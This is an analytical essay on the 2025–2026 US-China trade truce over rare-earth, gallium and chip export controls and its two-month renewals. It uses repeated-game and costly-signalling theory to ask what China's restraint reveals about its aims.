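The two governments publicly agreed on suspending the October controls but not on what would happen to earlier ones. The White House announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, for the benefit of American users and their suppliers around the world. It called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". In its statement on the day of the summit, reported by CGTN, MOFCOM did not mention general licences. It promised only to suspend the October measures for a year and to "study and refine specific plans".

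Reports of the American account differ because the White House changed its fact sheet of 1 November. The original text described the removal of controls that China had imposed "in April 2025 and October 2022". Fortune (2025) gave those dates on 1 November, and Outlook Business' *China to End Rare Earths Export Controls, Probes on US Companies* quoted the full sentence. A copy of the White House page saved by the accounting firm KPMG has the new wording, "since 2023". A clock at the top of that copy shows that the US government had been shut down for 36 days, so the wording had changed by about 6 November. The fact sheet still carries its original date.

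The first version was almost certainly a mistake, because China introduced no mineral controls in October 2022, when BIS issued its first major chip rule. The newer wording makes more sense because it covers the gallium and germanium licensing of 2023, the graphite and antimony rules that followed, and the rare-earth licensing of April 2025. It is still too broad as a description of the controls as a whole, since the promised licences did not cover tungsten and the other metals China restricted in February 2025.

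MOFCOM's next actions were much closer to its own account. On 7 November it suspended the six October notices. On 9 November it also suspended the second clause of Announcement 46, a step that neither government had named in its first summary. It did not withdraw the April licensing or mention general licences in either November notice.

China had offered general licences for some dual-use items since 2009, and MOFCOM had said on 12 October, more than two weeks before Busan, that it would consider them for rare earths. Geopolitechs concluded that the controls would remain, with longer permits for eligible companies. MOFCOM did issue some general licences that December, so the White House had exaggerated a real concession.

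Even the White House still treated the earlier controls as a problem in May 2026. After another summit that month, it announced that China would address American concerns about shortages of rare earths, including yttrium and scandium, which defence companies, aircraft makers and chipmakers use. BusinessWorld's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) reported that the April 2025 rules still tightly restricted some exports. The US government would not have needed a further promise about those controls if China had removed them in practice at Busan.

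The White House also overstated China's tariff cuts. It announced that China would suspend all the retaliatory tariffs it had declared since 4 March 2025. Morrison Foerster found that China had ended its extra duties on specified farm products but kept a 10% tariff on all American goods. The exchange was still even, since the United States kept its own 10% reciprocal tariff.

### Who gave up more

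Most of the measures the two sides suspended were very new. The affiliates rule had been in force for six weeks, and US port fees for less than four. Much of China's October package had not yet taken effect, and MOFCOM suspended the battery controls the day before they were due to begin. The 100% tariff never took effect. Suspending these measures mostly returned the two governments to where they had been in mid-September.

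China gave up more of its older measures. It suspended its 11-month-old ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, ended extra tariffs on American farm goods, lifted restrictions on some US companies and promised large soybean purchases. China lost little by some of these concessions. Geopolitechs described the blacklisted American companies as mostly defence businesses with few sales in China, and minerals had been getting through the ban for months. AXT's experience also shows that exporters might still not get a licence to ship to the United States after China suspended the ban.

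The main older measure the United States gave up was half of the fentanyl tariff, a cut of 10 percentage points that was worth a lot to Chinese exporters. It reduces the duty on every $100 billion of imports by $10 billion, though part of that saving would go to American importers and their customers rather than to China. Unlike most of the terms, the cut had no expiry date.

China's most important gain may have been that the United States agreed to bargain over an export control. American officials had usually presented such controls as national security measures that were not negotiable. The London deal had already weakened this position, but under that deal BIS withdrew only letters to particular companies, whereas the affiliates rule was a published regulation that applied worldwide. Morrison Foerster noted that many saw a negotiated change to such a rule as a break with past practice,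 and Geopolitechs thought China could present it as the end of a "myth" that US export controls were non-negotiable.

The concession was limited because BIS wrote the rule's return into the same regulation that suspended it. The restrictions would come back unless the US government acted again. China, too, had only paused its October package, and it had shown foreign companies what a full set of controls might look like. Keeping these threats in place put little burden on either government, but manufacturers outside both countries had to prepare for rules that might never apply to them.

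China made more concessions, but the US concession was more unusual. Each country kept the controls that mattered most to it. The United States kept its main chip rules, and China kept the April licensing requirements that had halted production at car factories.

The most telling evidence of China's aims is that it accepted a deal without relief from the main chip rules after threatening the broadest mineral controls it had ever announced. Trivium China judged in mid-October that China wanted the United States to stop all new hostile measures while talks continued, a much narrower aim than undoing the 2022 rules. The Busan terms fit that reading well, but China could also have asked for more in private and settled when it faced a 100% tariff. The public record does not show what its negotiators first demanded.

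## How the truce is kept: expiry dates, renewals and tests

The Busan agreement has no court to rule on complaints and no inspectors to check compliance. Each government relies on measures it has suspended and can restore. The United States has the affiliates rule, and China has the October 2025 controls and the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that the return of Chinese controls could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. If each government expects the other to restore its measures after a breach, both may do better by keeping the truce, even if neither trusts the other.

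### When keeping a truce pays

Game theorists call this a repeated game, because the same players face the same choice again and again. Suppose a government either keeps or breaks the truce in each period. A period of truce is worth R to it, and a period of renewed conflict is worth P. If it breaks the truce, it gets T in that period, while the other side has not yet reacted. For China, that might be a few months of holding back magnets while the affiliates rule is still suspended. T is the largest of the three values and P the smallest. The government gives the next period a weight of d compared with this one, so at d = 0.6 a benefit next period is worth 60% of the same benefit now.

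A government that always keeps the truce gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). One that breaks it gets T once and P in every later period, or T + dP/(1 − d) in total. Keeping the truce is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With illustrative values of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 (nobody can measure the real ones), the government keeps the truce if d is at least 2/4, or 0.5. If it then finds other suppliers, conflict hurts less, P rises to 2, and the threshold becomes 2/3, or about 0.67. A government with d = 0.6 would keep the truce in the first case, because keeping it is worth 7.5 and breaking it is worth 6.5. In the second case, the truce fails because breaking it is worth 8, while keeping it is still worth 7.5.

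Both countries are trying to raise their own P. China is building a chip industry that needs less foreign technology, and the United States is paying for mineral plants. In July 2026 the US government moved to limit key materials from China in defence supply chains, according to CNA's *US seeks to limit key materials from China, others* (2026). Analysts cited in MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) think Western alternatives are still years from making much difference, so renewed conflict would still be damaging for the United States for now. But as each country protects itself, it will gradually have less reason to keep the truce.

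The formula assumes that a breach leads to permanent conflict, which is harsher than what happened in 2025. The Geneva truce was failing by the end of May, and the two sides repaired it in London within two weeks. If a breach led to only one period of conflict before the truce resumed, the threshold would be (T − R)/(R − P). With the first set of numbers, this threshold is 1, so any government that cared even slightly more about the present than the future would break the truce. With two periods of conflict, the threshold falls to about 0.62. Quick reconciliation helps companies waiting for magnets, but it also reduces the penalty for the next breach.

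### Short terms and unclear breaches

The original suspensions lasted a year, and the current ones last two months. A shorter term lets each government respond sooner without breaking its commitment, because it can decline to renew. Each government also discounts the next term less, because that term starts sooner. A government that values next year at 0.6 times this one would, at a constant discount rate, value the next two months at about 0.92 times the present two, which is well above both thresholds.

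This advantage depends on both sides expecting another renewal. If the chance of renewal is q, the weight on the future falls from d to d × q. With d at 0.92 and a 70% chance of renewal, that weight is 0.64, which is enough to sustain the truce when P = 1 but not when P = 2. If both governments were sure that the truce would end on a particular date, q would be zero for the last term. Neither would then have future benefits to lose, so each would have a reason to break the truce first.

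Unclear breaches cause a different problem, because the formula assumes that each side can tell when the other has broken the truce. In 2025 it was hard to tell whether slow licensing counted as a breach. New American restrictions can be just as hard to classify when they cover subjects that the published Busan terms do not mention. A government can therefore get some of the benefit of a breach while denying that it committed one.

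If the other government then restores all its suspended measures, it may end the truce over an innocent delay, but if it does nothing, it encourages further delays. A limited response that keeps those measures suspended avoids both mistakes. China responded in roughly this way in June and August 2026.

### What China delivered after Busan

The record of Chinese supply is clearest for magnets. The table shows China's exports of rare-earth magnets to the United States before and after the agreement. Figures marked "about" are averages or were calculated from reported percentage changes.

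| Period | Magnet exports to the US, tonnes a month |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025, before the April controls | about 620 |
| May 2025, the low point | 46 |
| July 2025 | 619 |
| August 2025 | about 590 |
| July 2026 | about 640 |
| August 2026 | 512 |

Shipments in August 2026 were 11 times those of May 2025, but 13% lower than in August 2025 and about 17% below the monthly average before the controls. MiningMX, citing the Financial Times, reported that the US government thought China had not fully honoured a promise of uninterrupted supply. The consultancy Capital Economics said China "appears willing to test the limits of the truce" by slowing licence approvals.

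The August figures alone are weak evidence of that. China's magnet exports to Germany fell by 22% from a year earlier and those to Japan by 17%, both more than the fall for the United States. China had tightened its controls on Japanese companies after the Japanese prime minister's comments about Taiwan, which may explain part of the fall in exports to Japan but not the fall in exports to Germany. July shipments to the United States were slightly higher than a year before. If MOFCOM was slowing approvals in August, buyers outside the United States were affected too.

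A longer period gives more support to the American complaint. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China's magnet exports to the world reached a record in the first half of 2026, while exports to the United States remained "throttled". Chinese producers evidently had plenty of magnets to sell. Tariffs or a switch to other suppliers, for instance, could have reduced American demand, but weaker demand would not fully explain the low exports to the United States, because shortages of some materials persisted.

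Data on raw rare earths, which Chinese customs counts separately from magnets, are harder to interpret. ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026), from a Russian news agency, reports that China's total rare earth exports fell by 8.7% by weight in the first ten months of 2026. But October's exports were worth $82 million, 45% more than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). Higher prices or a shift towards more expensive elements could explain much of the difference. Neither figure shows how much went to American buyers.

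Several of the materials that matter most to weapons and aircraft stayed in tight supply in the United States well into 2026. China's exports of yttrium to the United States then rose in July. Smith (2026), in *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector*, described this as a possible reprieve for aircraft makers, which use yttrium in engine alloys and heat-resistant coatings. The increase came about two months after the White House announced that China would address such shortages, so political pressure may have helped.

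China's record is weakest on gallium, where AXT failed to get permits to export to the United States. It is unclear how many of MOFCOM's general licences for rare earths cover American customers, or whether the ministry has issued any for gallium.

Fulco reported in October, in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*, that Trump and Xi had made no headway on China's mineral restrictions at their September 2026 summit in Washington, and that the restrictions were still disrupting military and commercial supply chains. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

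China kept its mineral export rules suspended, as it had promised, but some American buyers still could not get the minerals they needed. The United States complained but kept its own suspensions in place, which suggests that it valued the partial supply more than the chance to punish China for the shortfall.

### June and August 2026: retaliation outside the truce

The US government kept the affiliates rule suspended but restricted Chinese companies in many other ways. In June 2026 the Pentagon labelled several leading Chinese technology firms as linked to China's military. China responded on 22 June by adding ten American organisations to its export control list and barring 46 American companies from government procurement, according to Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*. Chinese exporters could no longer sell dual-use items to the ten organisations, and nobody in any country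 could pass Chinese-made dual-use items on to them.

Two of the ten were MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build a supply of rare earths outside China. Cutting them off from Chinese equipment and materials could slow that work and so keep P low for the United States. The listing therefore served a longer-term purpose as well as responding to the Pentagon. It restored none of the measures China had suspended at Busan, but Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it showed "how fragile the bilateral truce is".

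On 5 August China announced a larger set of countermeasures, seven weeks before Xi was due in Washington. They had four main parts, described in China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026):

- MOFCOM would review every export of drones, key drone components and related technology to the United States case by case, with no access to simplified licensing.
- Chinese organisations and individuals could no longer deal with six American entities that had helped to enforce US sanctions over Xinjiang.
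- The government opened a national security review of imported printers and copiers.
- China's certification authority suspended follow-up factory inspections by US certification agencies.

*Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026), a CNBC report, says that China banned seven entities. The seventh was Compliance Testing, an Arizona company that China accused of helping the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator.

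MOFCOM blamed a long list of American actions, which it said "seriously violate" the presidents' consensus. Since Busan the FCC had restricted Chinese telecoms operators, testing laboratories, drones, consumer routers and submarine cables, and the United States had recently limited imports of advanced robots and power inverters. The United States had also added more than 40 Chinese companies to a list under its law against forced labour in Xinjiang, one day after the two countries' chief trade negotiators held talks.

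The published terms of the Busan deal contain no American promise to stop making such rules. In October 2025, Trivium China thought Beijing wanted a general freeze on hostile measures, and China may have understood the deal as one. The United States could reply that each new rule was a separate security matter. The same disagreement had arisen over the Geneva truce a year earlier, and the two governments had still not agreed on a public text to settle it.

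MOFCOM called its August response "overall restrained" and said it wanted to preserve stable trade relations. A government's description of its own conduct is poor evidence, but much of the package fits. China did not bring back the October controls or the gallium ban, and it mostly targeted the industries and agencies involved in the dispute. Its refusal to sell drones partly covered products the United States no longer allowed, since the FCC had already banned new models of Chinese drones. The limits on drone components could do more damage because they also affect American manufacturers that buy Chinese parts.

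Other parts of the package could last longer or spread. For the first time, China punished companies for helping to enforce the American forced-labour law. Importers that have to prove their goods contain nothing made with forced labour in Xinjiang now have to worry that China will sanction the companies that check them. The printer investigation was the first national security review of its kind in foreign trade, and the consultancy Eurasia Group thought China could extend the method to other sectors.

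Eurasia Group also noted that China had kept the measures reversible before the September talks. Peter Alexander, of the Shanghai consultancy Z-Ben Advisors, thought that both sides were inventing new restrictions in order to trade them away. If so, the August package was restrained partly because it was meant to improve China's bargaining position, and a response that ended the talks would have defeated that purpose. The truce passed this test, in that Xi's visit went ahead and the two sides extended the suspensions. But keeping the truce meant tolerating a growing number of restrictions that it did not cover.

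### Two months at a time

Bessent announced the extension on 23 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng. It moved the deadline from 10 November to 10 January 2027. Bessent said they were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things" but did not promise one by January. China's government said the extra time would let both sides evaluate how well they had carried out the existing deal, according to CNA's *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

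The summit did produce smaller agreements. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) lists an agriculture working group, American coal sales for 2027 and 2028, plans for communication about AI, and talks on reciprocal tariff cuts. These agreements raise R if the two sides carry them out, because each would then have more to lose from a breakdown. The $60 billion package of tariff cuts was still unfinished by November, according to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026).

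Each government then had to put the extension into law. The US published its notices on 6 November, and China published most of its own on 9 November, a day before the deadline. The table combines the Chinese list in The Express Tribune with the American one in Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

| Suspended or eased measure | Government | New end date |
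|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Port fees and related shipping measures | United States | 9 January 2027 |
| 178 exclusions from existing tariffs on Chinese goods | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Additional 24% tariff on American goods | China | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
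| Port fees on American-linked ships | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Export controls on 16 US entities and trade limits on 11 others | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Sanctions on five US-linked units of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean | China | Two-month extension |
| Second clause of Announcement 46 | China | 27 January 2027 |

Even with China's entity listings suspended, exporters still need a licence to sell dual-use items to the 16 American entities, and Chinese companies can apply for approval to trade with the other 11. MOFCOM says it will approve applications that meet its requirements.

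Most of these measures have expiry dates, which makes inaction risky. If officials had missed the November deadline, restrictions would have returned even though neither government had chosen to end the truce. But each renewal requires a visible decision, so the other side learns a little more from it than from silence.

The American side of the bargain had also changed. The United States had imposed its 2025 tariffs on China under an emergency-powers law, and courts had since held them invalid. The US government said it intended to replace them under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. China's tariff commission warned in November that it would watch US actions and adjust its own tariffs if necessary. Even if a replacement tariff were no higher than the old one, China could treat it as a new measure. The suspended tariffs had helped keep the truce in place.

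### The remote-access rule

On 16 November BIS restricted the remote use of advanced chips, which the main US rules had left largely open because they focused on who received the chips. A Chinese AI company could, for example, rent computing time in a Malaysian data centre and train its models on Nvidia processors that never entered China.

The new rule covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives a threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power) for certain data-centre access. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A small company could probably stay below the threshold, but a leading AI developer could not.

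BIS also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and chip exporters must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. BIS issued the rule without seeking public comment first, but gave companies with pending or continuing sales 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get the new licences.

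According to its text, the rule would make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced AI models on American chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule therefore affected the AI competition much more directly than the affiliates rule, which had provoked China's broadest mineral controls. Eurasia Group had warned in August that limiting Chinese companies' access to chips through cloud services would put the truce at risk.

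China objected the next day. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson said that the restrictions departed from the presidents' consensus and that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. The foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, the use of one country's law to control business in another, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's June listings had also applied to resellers in other countries.

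A week later, on 24 November, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, so MOFCOM could have retaliated by doing nothing and letting the ban return. A Chinese trade researcher told Global Times that the decision showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension is better evidence of a wish to keep the truce than a failure to respond would have been.

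China gave up little by this decision, however, because sales to American buyers still needed licences. The two governments may also have already planned the extension in September. Letting the ban return days after the presidents met in Shenzhen would have embarrassed Xi as well as Trump. Companies had 90 days to adapt to the American rule, so China could wait to see how strictly BIS enforced it before deciding on a response.

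Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still expected the chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal to test relations after the Shenzhen summit. By early December there was no clear public sign of the countermeasures that MOFCOM had threatened. The truce had then survived for only about three weeks after the kind of chip restriction that Eurasia Group thought might end it.

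The next deadline is 10 January 2027, when the suspensions of the affiliates rule and China's October controls both run out. The suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban lasts until 27 January. The 17-day gap probably has no strategic purpose, since the original suspensions also ended 17 days apart and the governments extended both by two months. But if the January talks failed, China could bring back the October controls first and hold the older ban in reserve while the US government decided whether to negotiate. Both dates fall before the 90-day period for the remote-access rule ends, so the two governments will have to decide whether to renew again before either knows the rule's full effect.

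## When restraint reveals an opponent's aims

China could gain from keeping the Busan truce whether its aims are modest or very large, so the truce's survival does not show which they are. Political scientists have studied since the Cold War how to tell what a rival wants from what it does, when it may have reason to hide its aims. Their main answer is that restraint is evidence of modest aims only if a more ambitious rival would have been less willing to show it.

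### Defensive acts that look aggressive

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of how governments misread each other. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. For example, the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Two states may arm in response to each other even if both want to keep things as they are.

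Jervis describes two failures of empathy that make this worse. Leaders may not see that their own measures frighten others, and they may assume that others know those measures are defensive. Anyone who objects then seems to them to have bad intentions. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that only an aggressor need fear it, and Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars.

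The US Bureau of Industry and Security describes its chip rules as protection against military uses of AI, and China's Ministry of Commerce describes its mineral licences as ordinary non-proliferation policy. Officials who believe their own government's description may mistake the other side's protests for a sign of guilt.

Governments pay special attention to acts that a purely defensive rival would have no reason to take. At a naval conference in London in 1930, Japan wanted 70% as many heavy cruisers as the United States, which would accept only 60%. A Japanese spokesman argued that the extra margin would make an American attack possible, so by insisting on it, the United States seemed to want to keep that option. Jervis warns that such inferences often go wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. Measures are also hard to classify as offensive or defensive.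 The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was one or the other depended on "which end of it you are looking at". A gallium licensing rule can keep the metal out of missile radars or deprive ordinary chip factories of it, and its wording would be the same in both cases.

Mistaking an aggressive state for a defensive one can be worse than the reverse. In the 1930s, British leaders thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. That defensive states can look aggressive is therefore no reason to assume a particular state is defensive.

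### What makes restraint informative

Reassurance is conduct meant to persuade a rival that one's aims are not threatening. According to Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, it can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Suppose restraint costs a state with limited aims c_L and a state with expansive aims c_E, and that either would gain B from being trusted afterwards. Restraint separates the two completely if

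c_L ≤ B < c_E

The limited-aims state then finds restraint worthwhile and the expansive state does not. If both states would lose less than B by holding back, both do so, and if both would lose more than B, neither does. In either case, an observer learns nothing about their aims.

Two states can face the same danger but lose different amounts by showing restraint. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) illustrates Kydd's model with the payoffs below. Here, cooperating means showing restraint, and defecting means taking advantage of the other side or guarding against it.

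| Payoff to a state with | Both cooperate | It cooperates, the other defects | It defects, the other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited aims | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expansive aims | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Both kinds of state lose 1 if the other side exploits their restraint. But only the expansive state would rather exploit a trusting partner than cooperate with it, so it also gives up a chance to gain when it shows restraint.

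The states play twice, and the first round's payoffs are α times as large as those in the table. Each state gives a probability t that the other has limited aims. Suppose that only limited-aims states cooperate in the first round, and that in the second they cooperate only with a partner that has done so. Cooperating in the first round instead of defecting then costs a limited-aims state α(1 − 2t) on average, but it costs an expansive state α. For either state, it adds an expected 2t in the second round, because there is a probability t of meeting a partner that will now cooperate. The condition becomes

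α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t < α

Suppose t = 1/3 and either state gains 2/3 from restraint. If α, the ratio of the first round's stakes to the second's, is 1, the limited-aims state loses 1/3 by holding back and the expansive state loses 1, so only the limited-aims state holds back. If α = 0.4, the expansive state loses only 0.4, so it holds back too. If α = 3, even the limited-aims state loses 1, so neither holds back. For this value of t, restraint reveals a state's aims only when the first round's stakes are between 2/3 and 2 times the second's.

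Kydd concludes, optimistically, that a suitable range of stakes exists however little the two sides trust each other. But with these payoffs the range shrinks as trust falls, and at t = 0.1 it runs only from 0.2 to 0.25. This gives some support to offensive realists, who think states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst. They argue that the right stakes seldom arise in practice, because restraint is usually either too dangerous for a peaceful state or too small a sacrifice to deter a hostile state from showing it too.

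The stakes in the mineral truce may often be too low for restraint to reveal China's aims. When China suspends a control for two months, it gives up two months of pressure, which even a very ambitious government could accept while it waited for a better moment. Continuing to supply gallium to the United States during a military crisis would be a much harder test of those aims.

### How far a belief should move

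Real governments are less predictable than the ones in the model, so restraint usually makes limited aims more or less likely without settling the matter. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let p be the observer's initial belief that the rival's aims are limited, a the chance that a limited-aims state would show restraint, and b the chance that an expansive state would. After seeing restraint, the observer should believe that the aims are limited with probability

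pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose p is 0.5 and a is 0.9. If an expansive state would hold back only 20% of the time, the result is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If it would hold back 70% of the time, the result is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 0.56. The rival behaves the same way in both cases, and the results differ only because an expansive state would be more likely to hold back in the second. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure the real ones.

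The starting belief matters too, as the same calculation shows for a sceptic and an optimist.

| Belief in limited aims before | After restraint, if an expansive state holds back 20% of the time | After restraint, if it holds back 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Repeated restraint strengthens the evidence only if each act is a separate test. With b at 0.7, three independent acts would raise a belief of 0.5 to about 0.68. Renewals of a truce are hardly independent, because a single decision to wait could produce all of them.

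The rule also applies when a state escalates. With a at 0.9, a limited-aims state escalates 10% of the time. If an expansive state escalates 30% of the time, seeing escalation lowers from 0.5 to 0.25 the probability that the state has limited aims, while seeing restraint raises it only to 0.56. Anyone who thinks an ambitious China would usually be patient should therefore learn little from its patience, but could learn a good deal from an escalation that a less ambitious government would have avoided. The controls of October 2025 are a doubtful example, since a government with limited aims might also have answered the affiliates rule forcefully.

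### Kinds of costly signal

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a government can use costs to make a message believable. It can sink costs by spending something at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. It can also tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters will hold it to.

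Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, asks two things about each cost: whether the sender pays it now or later, and whether it depends on what the sender does next. This gives four kinds:

- Sunk costs: the sender pays now and cannot get the money back.
- Instalment costs: the sender pays later, whether or not it keeps its word.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays now but can recover some of the cost by keeping its word.
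- Tied-hands costs: the sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word.

Quek calls reducible costs and tied-hands costs "contingent" because they depend on what the sender does later. Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's country, building it is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an instalment cost. When President Kennedy evacuated military families from the Guantanamo base in Cuba in October 1962, the cost was reducible, because the evacuation would have made a war less costly if one had come.

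China's mineral measures also mix them. The table gives the main costs to China and the closest of Quek's categories.

| Measure | Main cost to China | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement | Administration and lost sales while it lasts, though the system makes a later ban easier to run | Instalment, partly reducible if China carries out a threatened ban |
| Ban | Lost sales while it lasts, and customers who never come back | Instalment and sunk |
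| Suspension | Pressure it cannot apply in the meantime, and US retaliation if it ends the pause early | Instalment and tied hands |
| General licence | Less hold over approved customers, who can build up stocks | Instalment, becoming sunk as goods leave the country |

By giving up sales under a ban, China shows that it will accept losses to put pressure on the United States. This does not show that its aims are limited, since a state with large aims might be even more willing to accept such losses. Only the suspension of the ban and the general licence could reassure the United States, mainly through the exports they allow. MOFCOM can halt a general licence, but it cannot recall gallium already in an American warehouse, which would help the buyer through the next cut-off. The wafer maker AXT's failure to receive permits for exports to the United States is therefore stronger evidence of China's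 aims than the suspension of the ban that had blocked those permits.

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in an experiment with 1,707 American adults. Participants read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. With reducible costs, the average rating rose from 3.11 for a threat with no cost to 4.04 for a low-cost threat and 4.95 for a high-cost one. With the other three kinds, a low-cost threat was no more believable than one with no cost. The experiment tested threats, not reassurance, so it is only weak evidence that low-cost concessions may fail to persuade.

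Altman and Quek (2024) found almost no clear-cut cases of pure sunk costs outside the laboratory and argue that states prefer to spend resources on something useful, such as improving their chances in a war or paying some of its costs in advance. Mineral licensing fits this pattern because it gives China information about foreign buyers that it could use in a later dispute.

### Osgood's unilateral concessions

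In the early 1960s the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT), a way to reduce tension without first negotiating a treaty. One side would announce a concession in advance as part of a deliberate policy, invite the other side to respond in some form, and then make the concession. It would keep making concessions for a considerable time even if the other side did not respond at once. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

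According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), the step also had to be "in itself peaceful" and to give the other side something to copy. One suggestion was to make the American early-warning system work in both directions, so the Soviet Union could see that the United States did not intend to strike first. Another was to withdraw from some foreign bases.

Kennedy, who knew Osgood's book, tried something similar on 10 June 1963. In a speech at American University in Washington, he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and would not resume unless another country did. According to The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance* (2014), Soviet newspapers with about 10 million readers printed the speech in full, the authorities stopped jamming an American broadcast of it, and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, then matched the initiative.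 Both sides already wanted to avoid nuclear war, so the episode does not show that such a concession would work on a rival with much larger aims.

Osgood's idea was that one side makes a concession first and invites the other to reciprocate. China does the opposite when it answers a US rule with a new control, because it gives the United States a restriction to copy. The joint suspension of controls after Busan also differed from Osgood's idea, because each government suspended its controls in exchange for the other doing the same. China came closer in November 2026, when it extended the suspension of its gallium ban despite the new US rule on remote access to chips, but it did not invite the United States to make a concession in return.

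Strict reciprocity can even make trust harder to build. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a tension between getting a rival to cooperate in the short term and learning whether to trust it in the long term. If the United States reliably rewards restraint and punishes escalation, even a China with expansive aims has good reason to show restraint. In the Bayesian example, this would push b from 0.2 towards 0.7. The mutual threats that help keep the truce therefore make China's compliance weaker evidence of what it wants.

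### Reversible concessions and reversible punishments

Osgood's method requires concessions that are easy to withdraw, because a peaceful state would not dare to make them otherwise. But this also makes them safe for a hostile state to make. Jervis recommends dividing a large exchange into small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. This helps cooperation, but small stakes also make it easier for a state to hide large aims.

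Kydd proposes building trust at low stakes before moving on to more important matters. The mineral truce has not clearly done this. A third or fourth two-month renewal on the same terms would repeat a test that China had already passed. China would take a larger step by repealing the October controls, or by granting American buyers enough licences to stockpile a year's supply of gallium. The United States could also take a larger step by repealing the affiliates rule.

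A punishment is much more useful in bargaining if it can be reversed. If the United States can get rare earths back by dropping a restriction, it has a reason to negotiate. It would gain much less by giving way if China had done permanent damage. Any government seeking concessions should prefer a reversible punishment, whether it wants a few concessions or many. MOFCOM's ability to lift a licensing rule is therefore better evidence of how China bargains than of how much it wants.

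### One act, three messages

A government can use the same measure to send three messages: that it can hurt its opponent, that it will stop if the opponent stops, and that it wants little. China sent the first in spring 2025, when its rare-earth licensing left carmakers short of magnets, and the second when it resumed shipments as the United States lifted its own restrictions. The third is much harder to prove.

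A trade union that ends a strike after winning a pay rise has shown that its strikes hurt employers and that it keeps to a settlement, but not what it will ask for next year. Even a very ambitious union would want a reputation for ending strikes when it gets its way, because employers would otherwise have little reason to settle.

Each message needs its own evidence. Lost production and higher prices can show that China is able to do harm. An observer could test its promise to stop by checking whether supplies recovered after the United States made concessions and stayed available as long as the United States kept its side of the bargain. Neither kind of evidence would show that China wants little. It would be better evidence if China, even without a deal, passed up an advantage that it could have taken safely and would have valued if its aims were large.

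Jervis warns that a state that relies on coercion may convince its rival that it is aggressive. When China threatened controls on foreign-made goods in October 2025, it made its power more obvious, but it also gave foreign governments reason to doubt that its aims were modest. Suspending those controls later could show that China would keep a bargain, but it may not have removed that doubt.

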